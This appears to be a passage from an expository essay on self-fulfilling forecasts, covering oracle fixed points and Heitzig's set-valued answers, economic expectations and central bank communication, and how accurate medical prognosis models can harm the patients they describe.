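Other ways of searching for a plausible story don't necessarily favour the stable answers. For example, a predictor might write a separate draft for every possible announcement and discard the drafts in which the forecaster turns out to be wrong. In the bank example, it would keep the drafts with 10%, 60% and 90%.

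A predictor can also arrive at a forecast by simulating a copy of itself with slightly less computing power. That copy simulates a weaker copy, and so on until one crashes. The copy just above the crashed one predicts what happens when no forecast appears. The next copy up predicts what happens when that forecast appears, and each further copy makes one more correction. If the chance of a run were 30% with no forecast, six corrections would bring the forecast down to about 10.5%.

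Ordinary use could have the same effect. If the operators repeatedly ask the same question, and each answer takes account of the last, the answers may change until they reach a fixed point. Two predictors with no information about themselves could also reach a fixed point together if each receives the other's forecasts.

These are thought experiments about hypothetical systems, and their outcomes depend on how a system searches for its answer. A predictor that revises its story piece by piece could get stuck before the story is consistent. Still, the thought experiments show that a predictor without knowledge of itself may give self-fulfilling answers, because believing that a reliable forecaster exists can be enough to produce them.

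### Answering with a set of probabilities

If the answer has to be a single number, someone or something must pick one of the fixed points. Bengio and colleagues would leave this to audited rules outside the predictor. Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities, determined by a mathematical rule specified in advance.

The response function now has to cover sets as well as single numbers. Let f(C) be the probability of a run after the newspaper announces the set C. If C contains a single number, f is the same as before. If C is the empty set ∅, the newspaper has declined to answer, and Heitzig calls f(∅) the no-information baseline. Suppose it is 30%.

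Requiring only that the outcome f(C) lie somewhere in C would still leave the oracle with a choice, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet the requirement. The full range from 0% to 100% always meets it too, but gives the reader no information. The requirement also doesn't account for how readers use a range. A depositor who reads "between 10% and 30%" may treat the risk as 30% and act on that.

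Heitzig therefore asks for strong self-consistency:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The right-hand side contains every outcome that would follow if readers adopted some part C′ of the announced set C as their answer. C must include all of these outcomes, so readers can't make the answer wrong by narrowing it down. C must also include nothing else, so every probability in it would come about if readers adopted some C′.

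This equation may have several solutions, but one of them is contained in all the others. Write F(C) for the right-hand side. A larger set has more parts, so enlarging C cannot remove anything from F(C). Let L be the intersection of all sets C for which F(C) ⊆ C. The full range is one such set. For each such C, L ⊆ C, so F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since this holds for every such C, F(L) ⊆ L. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is one of the sets in the intersection, and L ⊆ F(L). Hence F(L) = L. Every solution C satisfies F(C) ⊆ C, so it contains L.

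This is an instance of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, and unlike the 1954 proof, it doesn't require f to be continuous. The oracle reports L, which is Heitzig's least fixed point. L always contains the baseline, because the empty set is a subset of every set. If announcements have no effect on the event, L contains only the event's true probability, so the oracle gives an ordinary forecast.

The oracle's forecast is easiest to calculate if it may report only intervals. Heitzig's interval theorem assumes that the response to single forecasts is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises. It also assumes a no-overshoot condition, which means that announcing a range never produces an outcome outside the range of outcomes that its individual numbers would produce. Under these assumptions, the oracle reports the interval between the baseline and the fixed point that repeated corrections would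 reach from there.

In the bank example, corrections starting from 30% lead to 10%, so the newspaper reports "between 10% and 30%". If readers settle on 10%, the chance of a run is 10%, and if they settle on 30%, it is 24.6%. By the no-overshoot condition, the chance of a run after the whole range is published lies between these two figures, so the published range is correct. (The curve falls slightly for forecasts below 0.7%, but the calculation never uses forecasts that low.)

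### What the set-valued answer costs

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline were 59%, the newspaper would report 10% to 59%, and if it were 61%, it would report 61% to 90%. The baseline may also be a poor stand-in for having no information, because depositors may panic if a newspaper that usually publishes a figure suddenly declines to.

Heitzig offers a variant that treats all the fixed points alike. It reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and all the fixed points. For the bank, the smallest such interval runs from 10% to 90%. The interval is the same whether the baseline is 59% or 61%, but a depositor learns very little from it. The oracle has no choice to make under either version, but Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so the designers still have to choose between them.

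If the answer doesn't have to be an interval, it can also have gaps. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and the forecasts that would come true are 10%, 80% and 90%. Vague answers unsettle her and pull the outcome towards 40%, which is also the baseline. The smallest self-consistent set then runs from 10% to about 26%, with isolated points up to 40%, and leaves out the two optimistic forecasts, 80% and 90%. The isolated points appear because her reaction to vagueness violates the no-overshoot condition. Depositors might violate it too, if a wide range frightened them more than any single number in it.

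The oracle also needs information about how people would react to reports it never makes. There are 101 possible forecasts in whole percentage points, but 5,151 intervals with whole-number ends, counting single numbers. An outcome is observed only for the interval the newspaper publishes. The interval theorem reduces what the oracle needs to the baseline and a chain of single forecasts, but someone still has to check the theorem's assumptions.

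Heitzig would have one network estimate these reactions and a separate search calculate the set. Training would reward the network only for accuracy, so it would get no direct reward for the answer the search selects. However, an error in an estimate can't be corrected if the estimate is never tested. If the network put the baseline at 61% when it was really 59%, the newspaper would publish "61% to 90%", and nobody would find out what would have happened if it had published nothing.

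## How do economists and central banks treat forecasts that move the economy?

A forecast can affect a market even if nobody publishes it. Farmers who expect a high price next season plant more, and the larger crop lowers the price. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), Muth proposed that firms' expectations are rational, meaning that on average they match the predictions of the correct economic theory. Individual firms may still guess badly, but their errors roughly cancel unless many make the same mistake.

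If the price averages f(e) when producers expect e, rational expectations require f(e) = e. This is the fixed-point condition for a correct public forecast, with the market's shared expectation in place of the announcement. Muth justified this condition by arguing that if a theory predicted prices better than firms did, someone who knew the theory could profit by storing the goods, running a firm or selling forecasts. That opportunity disappears only when firms expect what the theory predicts. Muth concluded that a public prediction would have no substantial effect unless it drew on inside information. This answers Morgenstern only if producers already expect the fixed-point price.

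### Can people learn the right price?

Suppose the price is 15 − 0.5e in one market and 25 − 1.5e in another, where e is the price producers expect. The fixed point is 10 in both. Producers start by expecting 12, and afterwards they expect either last season's price or the average of all past prices.

| Season | 15 − 0.5e, expecting the last price | 25 − 1.5e, expecting the last price | 25 − 1.5e, expecting the average |
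|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 10.50 | 14.50 | 14.50 |
| 3 | 9.75 | 3.25 | 8.88 |
| 4 | 10.13 | 20.13 | 9.81 |

Predicting that the next price will equal the last one works only if the slope of f is between −1 and 1. Predicting the average of past prices also works in the steeper market, because each new price changes the average less than the previous one did.

The general condition is called expectational stability, or E-stability. If expectations move gradually towards the price they produce, at a speed of f(e) − e, then the speed in the steeper market is 25 − 2.5e. This is positive below 10 and negative above it, so expectations return to 10 from either side. A fixed point is E-stable if the slope of f there is below 1, however negative it is. Evans and McGough (2020) set out the theorem for this kind of market in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*. If people keep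 re-estimating their forecasts statistically from all past data, they reach the fixed point with probability 1 when the slope is below 1 and with probability 0 when it is above 1. When there are several fixed points, the condition helps to show which ones people could learn.

Evans and McGough also point out that rational expectations are generally rational only if everyone else has them. If all the other producers in the first market expect a price of 12, the price will be 9, so a clever producer should expect 9 instead of 10.

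Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2003), in *Learning in Cobweb Experiments*, tested whether people learn the fixed point. They put 108 participants into 18 markets of six and asked them to predict the price for 50 rounds, paying more for smaller errors. The participants did not know the market's equations or that their forecasts set the price. The slope at the fixed point was −0.87, −1.96 or −7.75, so all the markets were E-stable, but if participants always predicted the previous price, only the markets with a slope of −0.87 would settle.

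The average price was statistically indistinguishable from the fixed point in 17 of the 18 markets. In the last 25 rounds, the variance of prices in the mildest markets was 0.29 to 0.32, close to the 0.25 that random shocks alone would produce. In the steepest markets it was 0.66 to 3.32, even though simulated producers who averaged past prices settled down there within about ten rounds. People therefore kept overshooting the fixed point for longer than E-stability had suggested.

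Muth had noted that economists also need to predict how expectations change when the structure of a market changes. In 1976, Robert Lucas turned this into a general objection to policy models, now called the Lucas critique. Suppose the government starts buying grain in the first market, which adds 3 to the price at any given level of expectations. An analyst who has only seen producers expect 10 will predict a price of 13. But producers who know about the policy will expect 12, and the price will be 12, because 18 − 0.5 × 12 = 12. A forecaster who estimates f from past announcements runs the same risk, because the public may respond differently to forecasts if the forecaster changes method, and the estimate would then be out of date.

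### Bank runs, sunspots and private information

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in 1983. In a simplified version, 100 depositors each put in $100, and the bank buys assets that gain 20% if held to the end but fetch only 80% of their cost if sold early. Ten depositors need their money early. If only they withdraw, the bank sells assets that cost $1,250 to pay them $1,000, and the remaining $8,750 grows to $10,500, or about $117 for each depositor who waits. If everyone withdraws, the bank raises only $8,000, so the first 80 people in the queue get $100 each and the rest get nothing. Each of the 90 depositors who can wait therefore does best by doing what the rest of the 90 do.

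Deposit insurance removes the bank-run equilibrium. In the model, the insurance costs nothing because depositors who know their money is safe have no reason to run, so the insurer never has to pay.

Without deposit insurance, an irrelevant event may determine which equilibrium occurs. Economists call a random event a sunspot if it affects the economy only because people believe it does, a usage that David Cass and Karl Shell made standard in 1983. If depositors ran whenever a certain newspaper forecast a run, and stayed calm whenever it did not, its forecasts would always be right, even if it chose them by coin toss. Economists use conditions such as E-stability to check whether people could learn to coordinate on such a signal.

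Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that multiple equilibria can depend on everyone knowing exactly the same facts. They wrote about currency attacks, but the argument also applies to banks. Suppose a bank survives if no more than a share s of its depositors withdraw. A depositor who stays gains $5 if the bank survives and loses $20 if it fails, so she stays only if she thinks survival is at least 80% likely. Each depositor estimates s with a small private error. Some banks are so weak that they will fail whatever depositors do, and some are strong enough to survive even if everyone withdraws.

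A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff between staying and withdrawing can't tell how many others have lower estimates, so to her every share of withdrawals from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The chance that the bank survives therefore equals the share of withdrawals it can withstand, and she is indifferent only if that share is 80%. Banks below that cutoff fail and banks above it survive, which leaves one equilibrium instead of two. That equilibrium isn't necessarily good, since a bank that could survive 70% of its depositors leaving will fail. Insurance that cut the loss from $20 to $5 would lower the cutoff to 50%.

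This result requires people's private information to be precise enough relative to the information they share. A very precise public forecast can give depositors something to coordinate on again and bring back the second equilibrium.

In 2002 Morris and Shin described a different cost of public forecasts, which arises even with a single equilibrium. Each person wants to act in line with the true state of the economy and also in line with what others do, with weight r on matching others. Let α be the precision of the public forecast and β that of each person's private information. The weight people put on the public forecast is then

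α / [α + β(1 − r)].

If the two sources are equally precise and r is 0.75, people put a weight of 80% on the public forecast, although 50% would give the best estimate of the truth. They overweight it because they know everyone else has seen it, and as a result its errors affect everyone's actions.

Making the forecast more precise moves people's actions further from the truth only if α < β(1 − r)(2r − 1). The right-hand side is at most β/8, when r is 0.75. Lars Svensson used this in 2006 to argue that the model actually supports publication, because a central bank's forecast is probably at least an eighth as precise as private individuals' information.

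### What a central bank's forecast assumes

To forecast inflation, a central bank has to assume something about interest rates, which it sets itself. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) compares three common assumptions. The bank can assume that its rate will stay where it is, which is least realistic in a crisis. It can use the path that financial markets expect, as the European Central Bank and the Bank of England do, but that path is often wrong. In 2010 and 2011, for example, markets expected the Bank of England to raise rates, and it did not. Or a central bank can assume the policy it would probably follow, as those of Canada, Norway, Sweden and New Zealand do.

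The assumption about interest rates changes what a forecast means. Suppose a central bank with a 2% inflation target forecasts 1.5% inflation if rates follow the path markets expect. The bank is hinting that it will set lower rates than that. If it does and inflation comes out at 2%, the forecast has served its purpose, although an auditor who ignored the assumption would record an error.

A central bank that publishes its own expected interest rate also has to make clear whether it is forecasting or promising. Jeffrey Campbell and colleagues named the two kinds of statement in 2012. A Delphic statement, named after the Greek oracle, is a forecast of the bank's own actions, which may change when the data change. An Odyssean statement is a commitment, named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could not act on a later temptation. The difference is less clear in practice.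 Coroneo cites evidence that a bank's announced interest-rate paths may influence its later decisions, so a rate forecast can come true partly because the bank is reluctant to contradict it.

### Do published forecasts move expectations?

Since 2012 the US Federal Reserve has published the "dot plot", which shows where each of its policymakers thinks interest rates should go. The Chicago Fed's *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026) measures how releases from 2015 to 2026 affected market expectations. It compares the surprise in each release, calculated as the median dot minus the value market participants had predicted in a survey, with that day's change in market interest rates. When the median was 0.25 percentage points higher than expected, the forecast implied by market rates rose by about 0.05 points. The result was almost the same in the half hour around each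 release, when little other news could affect rates.

Investors treat the Fed's dots as uncertain forecasts, because their own forecasts would have moved one for one with a firm promise. Over about two quarters, the market's forecast rose to roughly 0.18 points above its starting level, and the rate itself ended up there too. That doesn't show that publishing the dots moved the rate, because the Fed sets the rate and the dots may only have revealed what it already intended. The estimates of these later movements are also imprecise.

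Private forecasters may also rely for too long on the dots, which the Fed updates only once a quarter. *Anchored to the Dot Plot* (Engstrom, 2026) finds that the dots predict interest rates better than consensus surveys and several market measures at many horizons, but errors in private forecasts suggest that forecasters still rely on old dots after new information arrives. This resembles the overweighting in Morris and Shin's model, although forecasters could be slow to update for other reasons. Firms may have the opposite bias. SUERF's *Public signals and private biases in firms' inflation expectations* reports that firms trust their private information too much, and that public information makes their collective expectations adjust faster.

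A forecaster's recent record matters too. In a paid experiment described in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, McMahon and Rholes found that participants judged a central bank mainly by its latest forecasts, especially when those forecasts had been poor.

Asking people how they would react to an announcement may exaggerate its effect. *Information Treatments, Hypotheticals, and Event Studies* (Binder, Georgarakos and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after the Fed's September 2025 rate cut. People associated a cut with lower inflation and unemployment. But asking them about imagined cuts produced much larger effects than telling randomly chosen people about the real one, or comparing answers from before and after it.

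Economists disagree about whether people learn about the economy from the Fed's rate decisions. In theory, an unexpected rate rise should make people expect weaker growth, but several studies found that forecasters became more optimistic. One explanation is the "information effect", in which people infer that the Fed knows something good about the economy. Bauer and Swanson (2023) argue in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”* that good public news about the economy leads the Fed to raise rates and forecasters to raise their forecasts. They find little or no information effect once they account for that news. Financial market reactions and their survey of professional forecasters support the same conclusion.

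Newer evidence is divided. *Financial Market Effects of FOMC Communication* (Acosta, Ajello, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) finds that unexpected tightening lowers expected inflation and the prices of risky assets, as the conventional theory predicts. *Nonmonetary News in Fed Announcements* (2026) finds that riskier corporate bonds do better than safer ones after unexpected tightening, which suggests that investors read the tightening as good news about the economy. The Chicago Fed study supports Bauer and Swanson. Allowing for surprises in the Fed's growth and inflation forecasts reduced the effect of the dots only from 0.23 to 0.20 points per point of surprise, so investors seem to learn mostly about how the Fed will set rates.

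Nearly all of this evidence concerns expectations and asset prices. It is much harder to establish whether published forecasts change inflation or employment, because the news that affects the forecasts also affects the economy.

The Fed has become less willing to publish forecasts. In June 2026 its new chair, Kevin Warsh, submitted no rate projection, so the dot plot had 18 dots instead of 19 (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues that Warsh is probably right to think the dots are more trouble than they are worth. But frequent misses are a weak reason to drop the dots if private forecasters do worse, as Engstrom's comparison suggests. Coroneo also cites studies in which publishing the dots reduced uncertainty about future policy.

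### The European Central Bank's promise of 2012

In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro. They demanded high interest rates on these countries' debt, which made the debt harder to repay. Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, described this as a "bad equilibrium" sustained by self-fulfilling expectations. In July he promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank announced that it would buy the bonds of struggling governments, with no fixed limit, if they accepted conditions on their policies.

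The European Central Bank never had to buy a bond under its Outright Monetary Transactions programme because its promise to do so was credible, much as credible deposit insurance can prevent bank runs. Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza estimated that the announcements of the programme lowered the yields on two-year Spanish and Italian bonds by about two percentage points, while German and French yields hardly moved.

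Draghi lowered yields by promising to buy government bonds, which changed what would happen if investors sold and so changed the response function itself. A forecast of lower yields would have left investors with the same reasons to sell. The fall in yields does not prove that there were two equilibria, because investors may also have concluded that the central bank would bear some of the losses if a government defaulted.

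### When traders use the forecast

A pricing formula can also change prices once traders use it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied this in 2003 using the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. The formula calculates an option's value from several quantities, including the share's volatility. Economists can test the formula by using market prices to work out the volatility they imply. If the formula is right, options on the same share that expire on the same date should all imply the same volatility, whatever their fixed price.

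When the Chicago options exchange opened in 1973, prices fitted the Black-Scholes formula poorly. Traders began to carry sheets of values calculated with the formula, some of them sold by Fischer Black, one of its inventors. They bought options priced below these values and sold those priced above them, which pushed prices towards the formula. By the late 1970s the fit was good. MacKenzie and Millo point out that trading had also become cheaper and borrowing easier, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions, so traders' use of the formula was only part of the reason.

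Option prices stopped matching the formula after the stock market crash of October 1987. Options that protect against a large fall have since cost more than the formula implies. MacKenzie later suggested that the theory may have contributed to this change. Some large investors had used it to design portfolio insurance, which required them to sell as prices fell. Their selling may have deepened the crash that made traders stop trusting the formula.

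In a 2026 essay, the law professor Saul Levmore asks what happens when the market recognises one person as an oracle. His main example is the investor Warren Buffett. If Buffett buys a share at $30, others copy him and the price may rise to $33, so his judgement immediately appears correct. The rise lasts only if the company's earnings eventually justify it.

Levmore also claims, more surprisingly, that an oracle's warning can defeat itself. Suppose private equity firms, which invest in companies that are not publicly traded, can find four companies that would return 16%, 12%, 8% and 4%, an average of 10%. Buffett warns that private equity is overvalued, and half of the money leaves. If the firms can tell good companies from bad, they will now back only the best two, and their average return will rise to 14%. Buffett will look wrong, although he may have been right about the industry when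 he spoke.

The argument requires private equity firms to be good at ranking companies, and investors to follow Buffett without anticipating the effect of everyone else doing the same. Levmore accepts that it is hard to test because many other things affect private equity returns. He also expects the effect to disappear with repetition, as investors learn to anticipate it and both the oracle and the market become accurate, which is close to Muth's position. Before that happens, he would test an oracle's skill by keeping its predictions secret until the outcomes are known.

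## Can an accurate medical prognosis harm the patients it describes?

An accurate prognosis can harm patients if it leads doctors to withhold a treatment that would have helped them. If the patients then die, the prognosis seems to have been right.

Suppose a hospital gives the same treatment to 200 patients, whom a blood test can divide into groups A and B of 100 each. In group A 40% survive, compared with 60% in group B, and a model trained on these records predicts exactly those survival rates. The treatment is scarce and has unpleasant side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with a more than 50% chance of survival. Among the next 200 patients, group B does as well as before, but group A goes untreated and only 10% survive, which raises total deaths from 100 to 130.

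Hospitals often judge a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it separates patients who survive from those who die. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| | Everyone treated | Only group B treated |
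|---|---|---|
| Survivors and deaths | 100 and 100 | 70 and 130 |
| Possible pairs of a survivor and a death | 10,000 | 9,100 |
| Pairs in which the survivor had the better forecast | 3,600 | 5,400 |
| Pairs with equal forecasts | 4,800 | 3,300 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.77 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think its model had improved, when all that had changed was that 30 more people died.

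The forecast of 40% for group A was not a fixed point, since only 10% survived once the hospital had acted on it. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will predict 10%, group A will again go untreated, and 10% will survive. In fact 10% is the only forecast for group A that can come true. Any forecast up to 50% leads to 10% survival, and any forecast above 50% leads to 40%. A model that wrongly gave group A a 55% chance would save 30 lives. (In the earlier example with a 70% threshold, the hospital treated the patients at highest risk, and no single forecast could come true.)

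### When better discrimination means harm

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a rising AUC accompanies harm. They consider a hospital that treated either all or none of its patients until a model led it to treat only one of two groups. Since only one group's treatment changes, the AUC rises if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens. The gap can widen because patients with a poor prognosis do worse or because those with a good prognosis do better, so the AUC is hard to interpret without knowing whose treatment changed.

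| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only good prognosis treated | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only good prognosis treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only poor prognosis treated | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Only poor prognosis treated | Harm | Benefit |

The two-group example belongs in the top row. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment, which is looser than requiring f(p) = p. They prove that this always happens if the treatment helps both groups and the hospital gives it only to patients with a good prognosis. This holds however well the model predicted beforehand, so an excellent validation result does not guarantee that patients will benefit. In their simulations, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even with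 treatments that help on average and have no extreme effects.

The paper's main example is a hospital that wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy. It treats only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited most. The model predicts survival accurately, but the hospital wrongly assumes that treatment will not help patients with a poor prognosis. Doctors reason this way in practice too. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis a treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

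Checking calibration, the match between predicted and observed frequencies, would have revealed the harm in the two-group example, because the model predicted 40% survival for group A and only 10% survived. But good calibration doesn't show that a model helps patients. Suppose a model predicts 40% survival for a group, and 40% survive before and after the hospital starts using it. Survival has not changed, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment.

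That conclusion may not hold outside the two-group setting. If a treatment helps some patients with the same forecast and harms others, withdrawing it could change who survives without changing how many do. The result also compares a model only with the practice that preceded it. The retrained model in the two-group example is perfectly calibrated on both the old and new records because both already reflect the harm.

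### Withdrawal of life support after cardiac arrest

Many patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and most of those who die do so after doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor recovery. Mertens, King and colleagues point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2022) that if such a prognosis is wrong, no one will ever find out.

A model trained on these patients' records can inherit the error. De-Arteaga and Elmer (2022), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, review the literature and identify four ways in which machine learning can create or strengthen self-fulfilling prophecies:

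- A model can absorb doctors' undue pessimism if its data do not account for their treatment decisions.
- Doctors and models can reinforce each other's forecasts.
- A model's own errors can start a new prophecy.
- A decision that was once correct can become a self-fulfilling prophecy as medicine improves.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) illustrates the last of these with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, and its model puts stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure below that threshold. Better machines might later raise these patients' chances, but the hospital couldn't learn this from its records, because none of these patients would have received ECMO.

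In *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's predictions depend on how it counts deaths after life-sustaining treatment is withdrawn. They used the records of 1,254 comatose patients at two medical centres, 29% of whom woke up. One model treated patients who died after withdrawal as people who would never have woken. Another used their records only up to the withdrawal and treated whether they would have woken later as unknown. The first model systematically predicted a lower chance of waking than the second for patients at higher risk of withdrawal.

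This comparison does not show which model is right. The second model assumes that patients whose support ended had the same prospects as similar patients whose support continued. If doctors withdrew support from people who were sicker in ways the records do not capture, its predictions are too optimistic.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 comatose patients in one hospital's registry. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest when limits on treatment might have played a part. Three or four experts from an international pool of 38 reviewed each case, and each expert estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if full treatment had continued. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put that chance at 1% or more.

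That figure depends on a low threshold and on the most optimistic expert in each group. All the experts agreed on a chance of at least 1% in 15.9% of cases, and of at least 10% in only 1.3%. The median estimate was below 1%. The experts could also have been too pessimistic, because they knew that the patients had died and they had learned to make prognoses in a field where withdrawal is common. They recognised the good prospects of 30 survivors whose outcomes the researchers had concealed, but nobody can check their estimates for the patients who died.

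The timing gives more reason for concern. Half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the patients who woke up took 91 hours or more.

The best evidence that doctors can identify hopeless cases comes from patients whose life support continued. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. The researchers looked at four warning signs: absent eye reflexes, a severely abnormal recording of brain activity, no response in the brain to nerve stimulation, and a high blood level of an enzyme released by damaged nerve cells. All 16 patients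 who had at least two of these signs by the end of the second week had a poor outcome.

Sixteen patients are too few to prove that the prognosis is never wrong. If 10% of such patients could recover, a sample of 16 would still contain no recoveries almost one time in five. However, Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy, where life-sustaining treatment was rarely or never withdrawn. Those studies also found no false alarms for any recommended pair of tests. Doctors there may still have given less intensive treatment to patients they expected to die.

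Goetze and colleagues also compared the 101 patients with 39 others whom they had excluded because doctors withdrew support early. The excluded patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued care, which suggests that most of these prognoses were correct.

Earlier and simpler assessments were less reliable. Of the 18 patients with exactly one warning sign in the first week, 5 went on to have a good outcome, as did 1 of the 15 with two or more. Guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis, but doctors often decide sooner. In *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest*, Lagebrant examined a large trial in which some patients had a formal assessment of their prognosis and others did not. Doctors withdrew life support from 36% of each group, but at a median of 141 hours with the assessment and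 53 hours without it. Some of the early withdrawals were for reasons other than brain damage. Self-fulfilling prognoses are therefore most likely among patients with early or uncertain results, and much less likely among those with several bad results in the second week.

### Do-not-resuscitate orders after brain haemorrhage

A do-not-resuscitate order is an instruction not to attempt to revive a patient whose heart stops. Doctors sometimes write one within hours of a brain haemorrhage, and patients who have one often receive less intensive care in general. Doctors judge the severity of the haemorrhage with the ICH Score, which adds up points for the size and location of the bleed, the depth of coma and the patient's age.

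Zahuranec, Morgenstern and colleagues (2010), in *Do-not-resuscitate orders and predictive models after intracerebral hemorrhage*, checked the score's predictions for 487 patients, 35% of whom had early do-not-resuscitate orders. Among patients with early orders, the score predicted a 30-day mortality of 64.8%, but 83.5% died. Among the rest, it predicted 26.6%, and 20.8% died. These errors largely cancelled out, so the score looked accurate over all patients, with a predicted mortality of 39.9% and an actual one of 42.7%.

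This pattern is consistent with the orders causing deaths, but also with doctors writing them for patients who were sicker than their scores suggested. The study cannot show which explanation is correct.

Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues (2015) came closer in *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage*. They followed 109 patients with reduced consciousness at five American hospitals who were to receive full care for at least five days. The ICH Score predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but 20.2% did. By 90 days, 27.1% had died and 21.5% were bedridden and needed constant help, while 29.9% could walk unassisted.

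The difference of 30 percentage points probably overstates the effect of full care. Of the 417 patients who might have qualified, the 148 who did not take part because they received early do-not-resuscitate orders were older and in deeper comas. The comparison adjusts for severity only as the score measures it. The score was also more than ten years old, and intensive care had improved since. Even so, doctors who quoted its figures to families would have been far too pessimistic about patients like those who took part.

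In *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) describe a centre where survival improved markedly after it introduced a package of early care. They attribute the improvement to a fall in early do-not-resuscitate orders, although the package also changed other parts of patients' care.

### Warnings that prevent the event

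A useful model can also appear to fail, as in the readmission example from Fybish and Susnjak. Suppose that without follow-up care, 50 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would be readmitted. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.74. The hospital calls and visits the high-risk patients, and only 10 of them are readmitted. Total readmissions fall from 60 to 20, but the AUC falls to 0.5 because the two groups now have the same readmission rate.

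A manager who saw only the AUC might scrap the model. Retraining it on the new records would be no better, as in the example with the 70% threshold. Those records show a 10% risk in both groups, so the hospital would stop the follow-up care and the 40 readmissions would return.

In the 1990s, researchers who trained models on American pneumonia records found that asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that care lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients who most needed care.

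A fall in AUC is still not evidence that a model has helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that a model may also perform worse because it transfers badly from the hospitals where researchers developed it to the hospital that uses it.

### Predicting what treatment would change

One remedy is to predict each patient's outcome with the treatment and without it. In the two-group example, the model would report a 40% chance of survival for group A with treatment and 10% without. Suppose the figures for group B are 60% and 50%. If the hospital can treat only 100 people, treating group B leaves 70 survivors among the 200 patients and treating group A leaves 90. The group with the worse prognosis should therefore get the treatment. (Whether a predictor has an incentive to report both figures honestly is a separate problem, because only one of them can be checked for each patient.)

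These forecasts need data in which similar patients received different treatment, ideally from a large randomised trial. Ordinary records can mislead even when they include every treatment. Suppose half of group A are frail and have a 20% chance of survival with treatment, while the other half have a 60% chance. If doctors treat only the stronger half and nobody records frailty, the data will show 60% survival with treatment, and the model will predict a 60% chance for frail patients too, three times their real chance. If doctors never treat a certain kind of patient, the records contain no evidence of how treatment would affect them.

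Recording treatment decisions and the reasons for them is therefore necessary but not sufficient. De-Arteaga and Elmer note that medical data leave out many of the actions that affect outcomes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though it accepts that a model would then have less to learn from. Because doctors withdraw support mainly from those who seem worst off, the remaining data could also be least informative about the patients for whom the forecast matters most. The most cautious approach, counting every uncertain death as a possible recovery, is hardly informative. In the 2025 expert review, it would have raised the share of good outcomes from 26% to as much as 86%.

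### Trials that randomise the model

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial to test whether using a model helps. Researchers give the model to a random selection of doctors or care teams, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other patients. In the two-group example, 50% of patients would survive under teams without the model and 35% under teams with it. The trial would detect this harm, which the AUC does not show, and nobody would need to know why doctors treated one patient and not another.

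Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is cheaper, but other changes in care can distort the result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also criticise regulators for looking mainly at accuracy. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and a paper from the European Medicines Agency both call for monitoring after deployment, but mostly of predictive performance.

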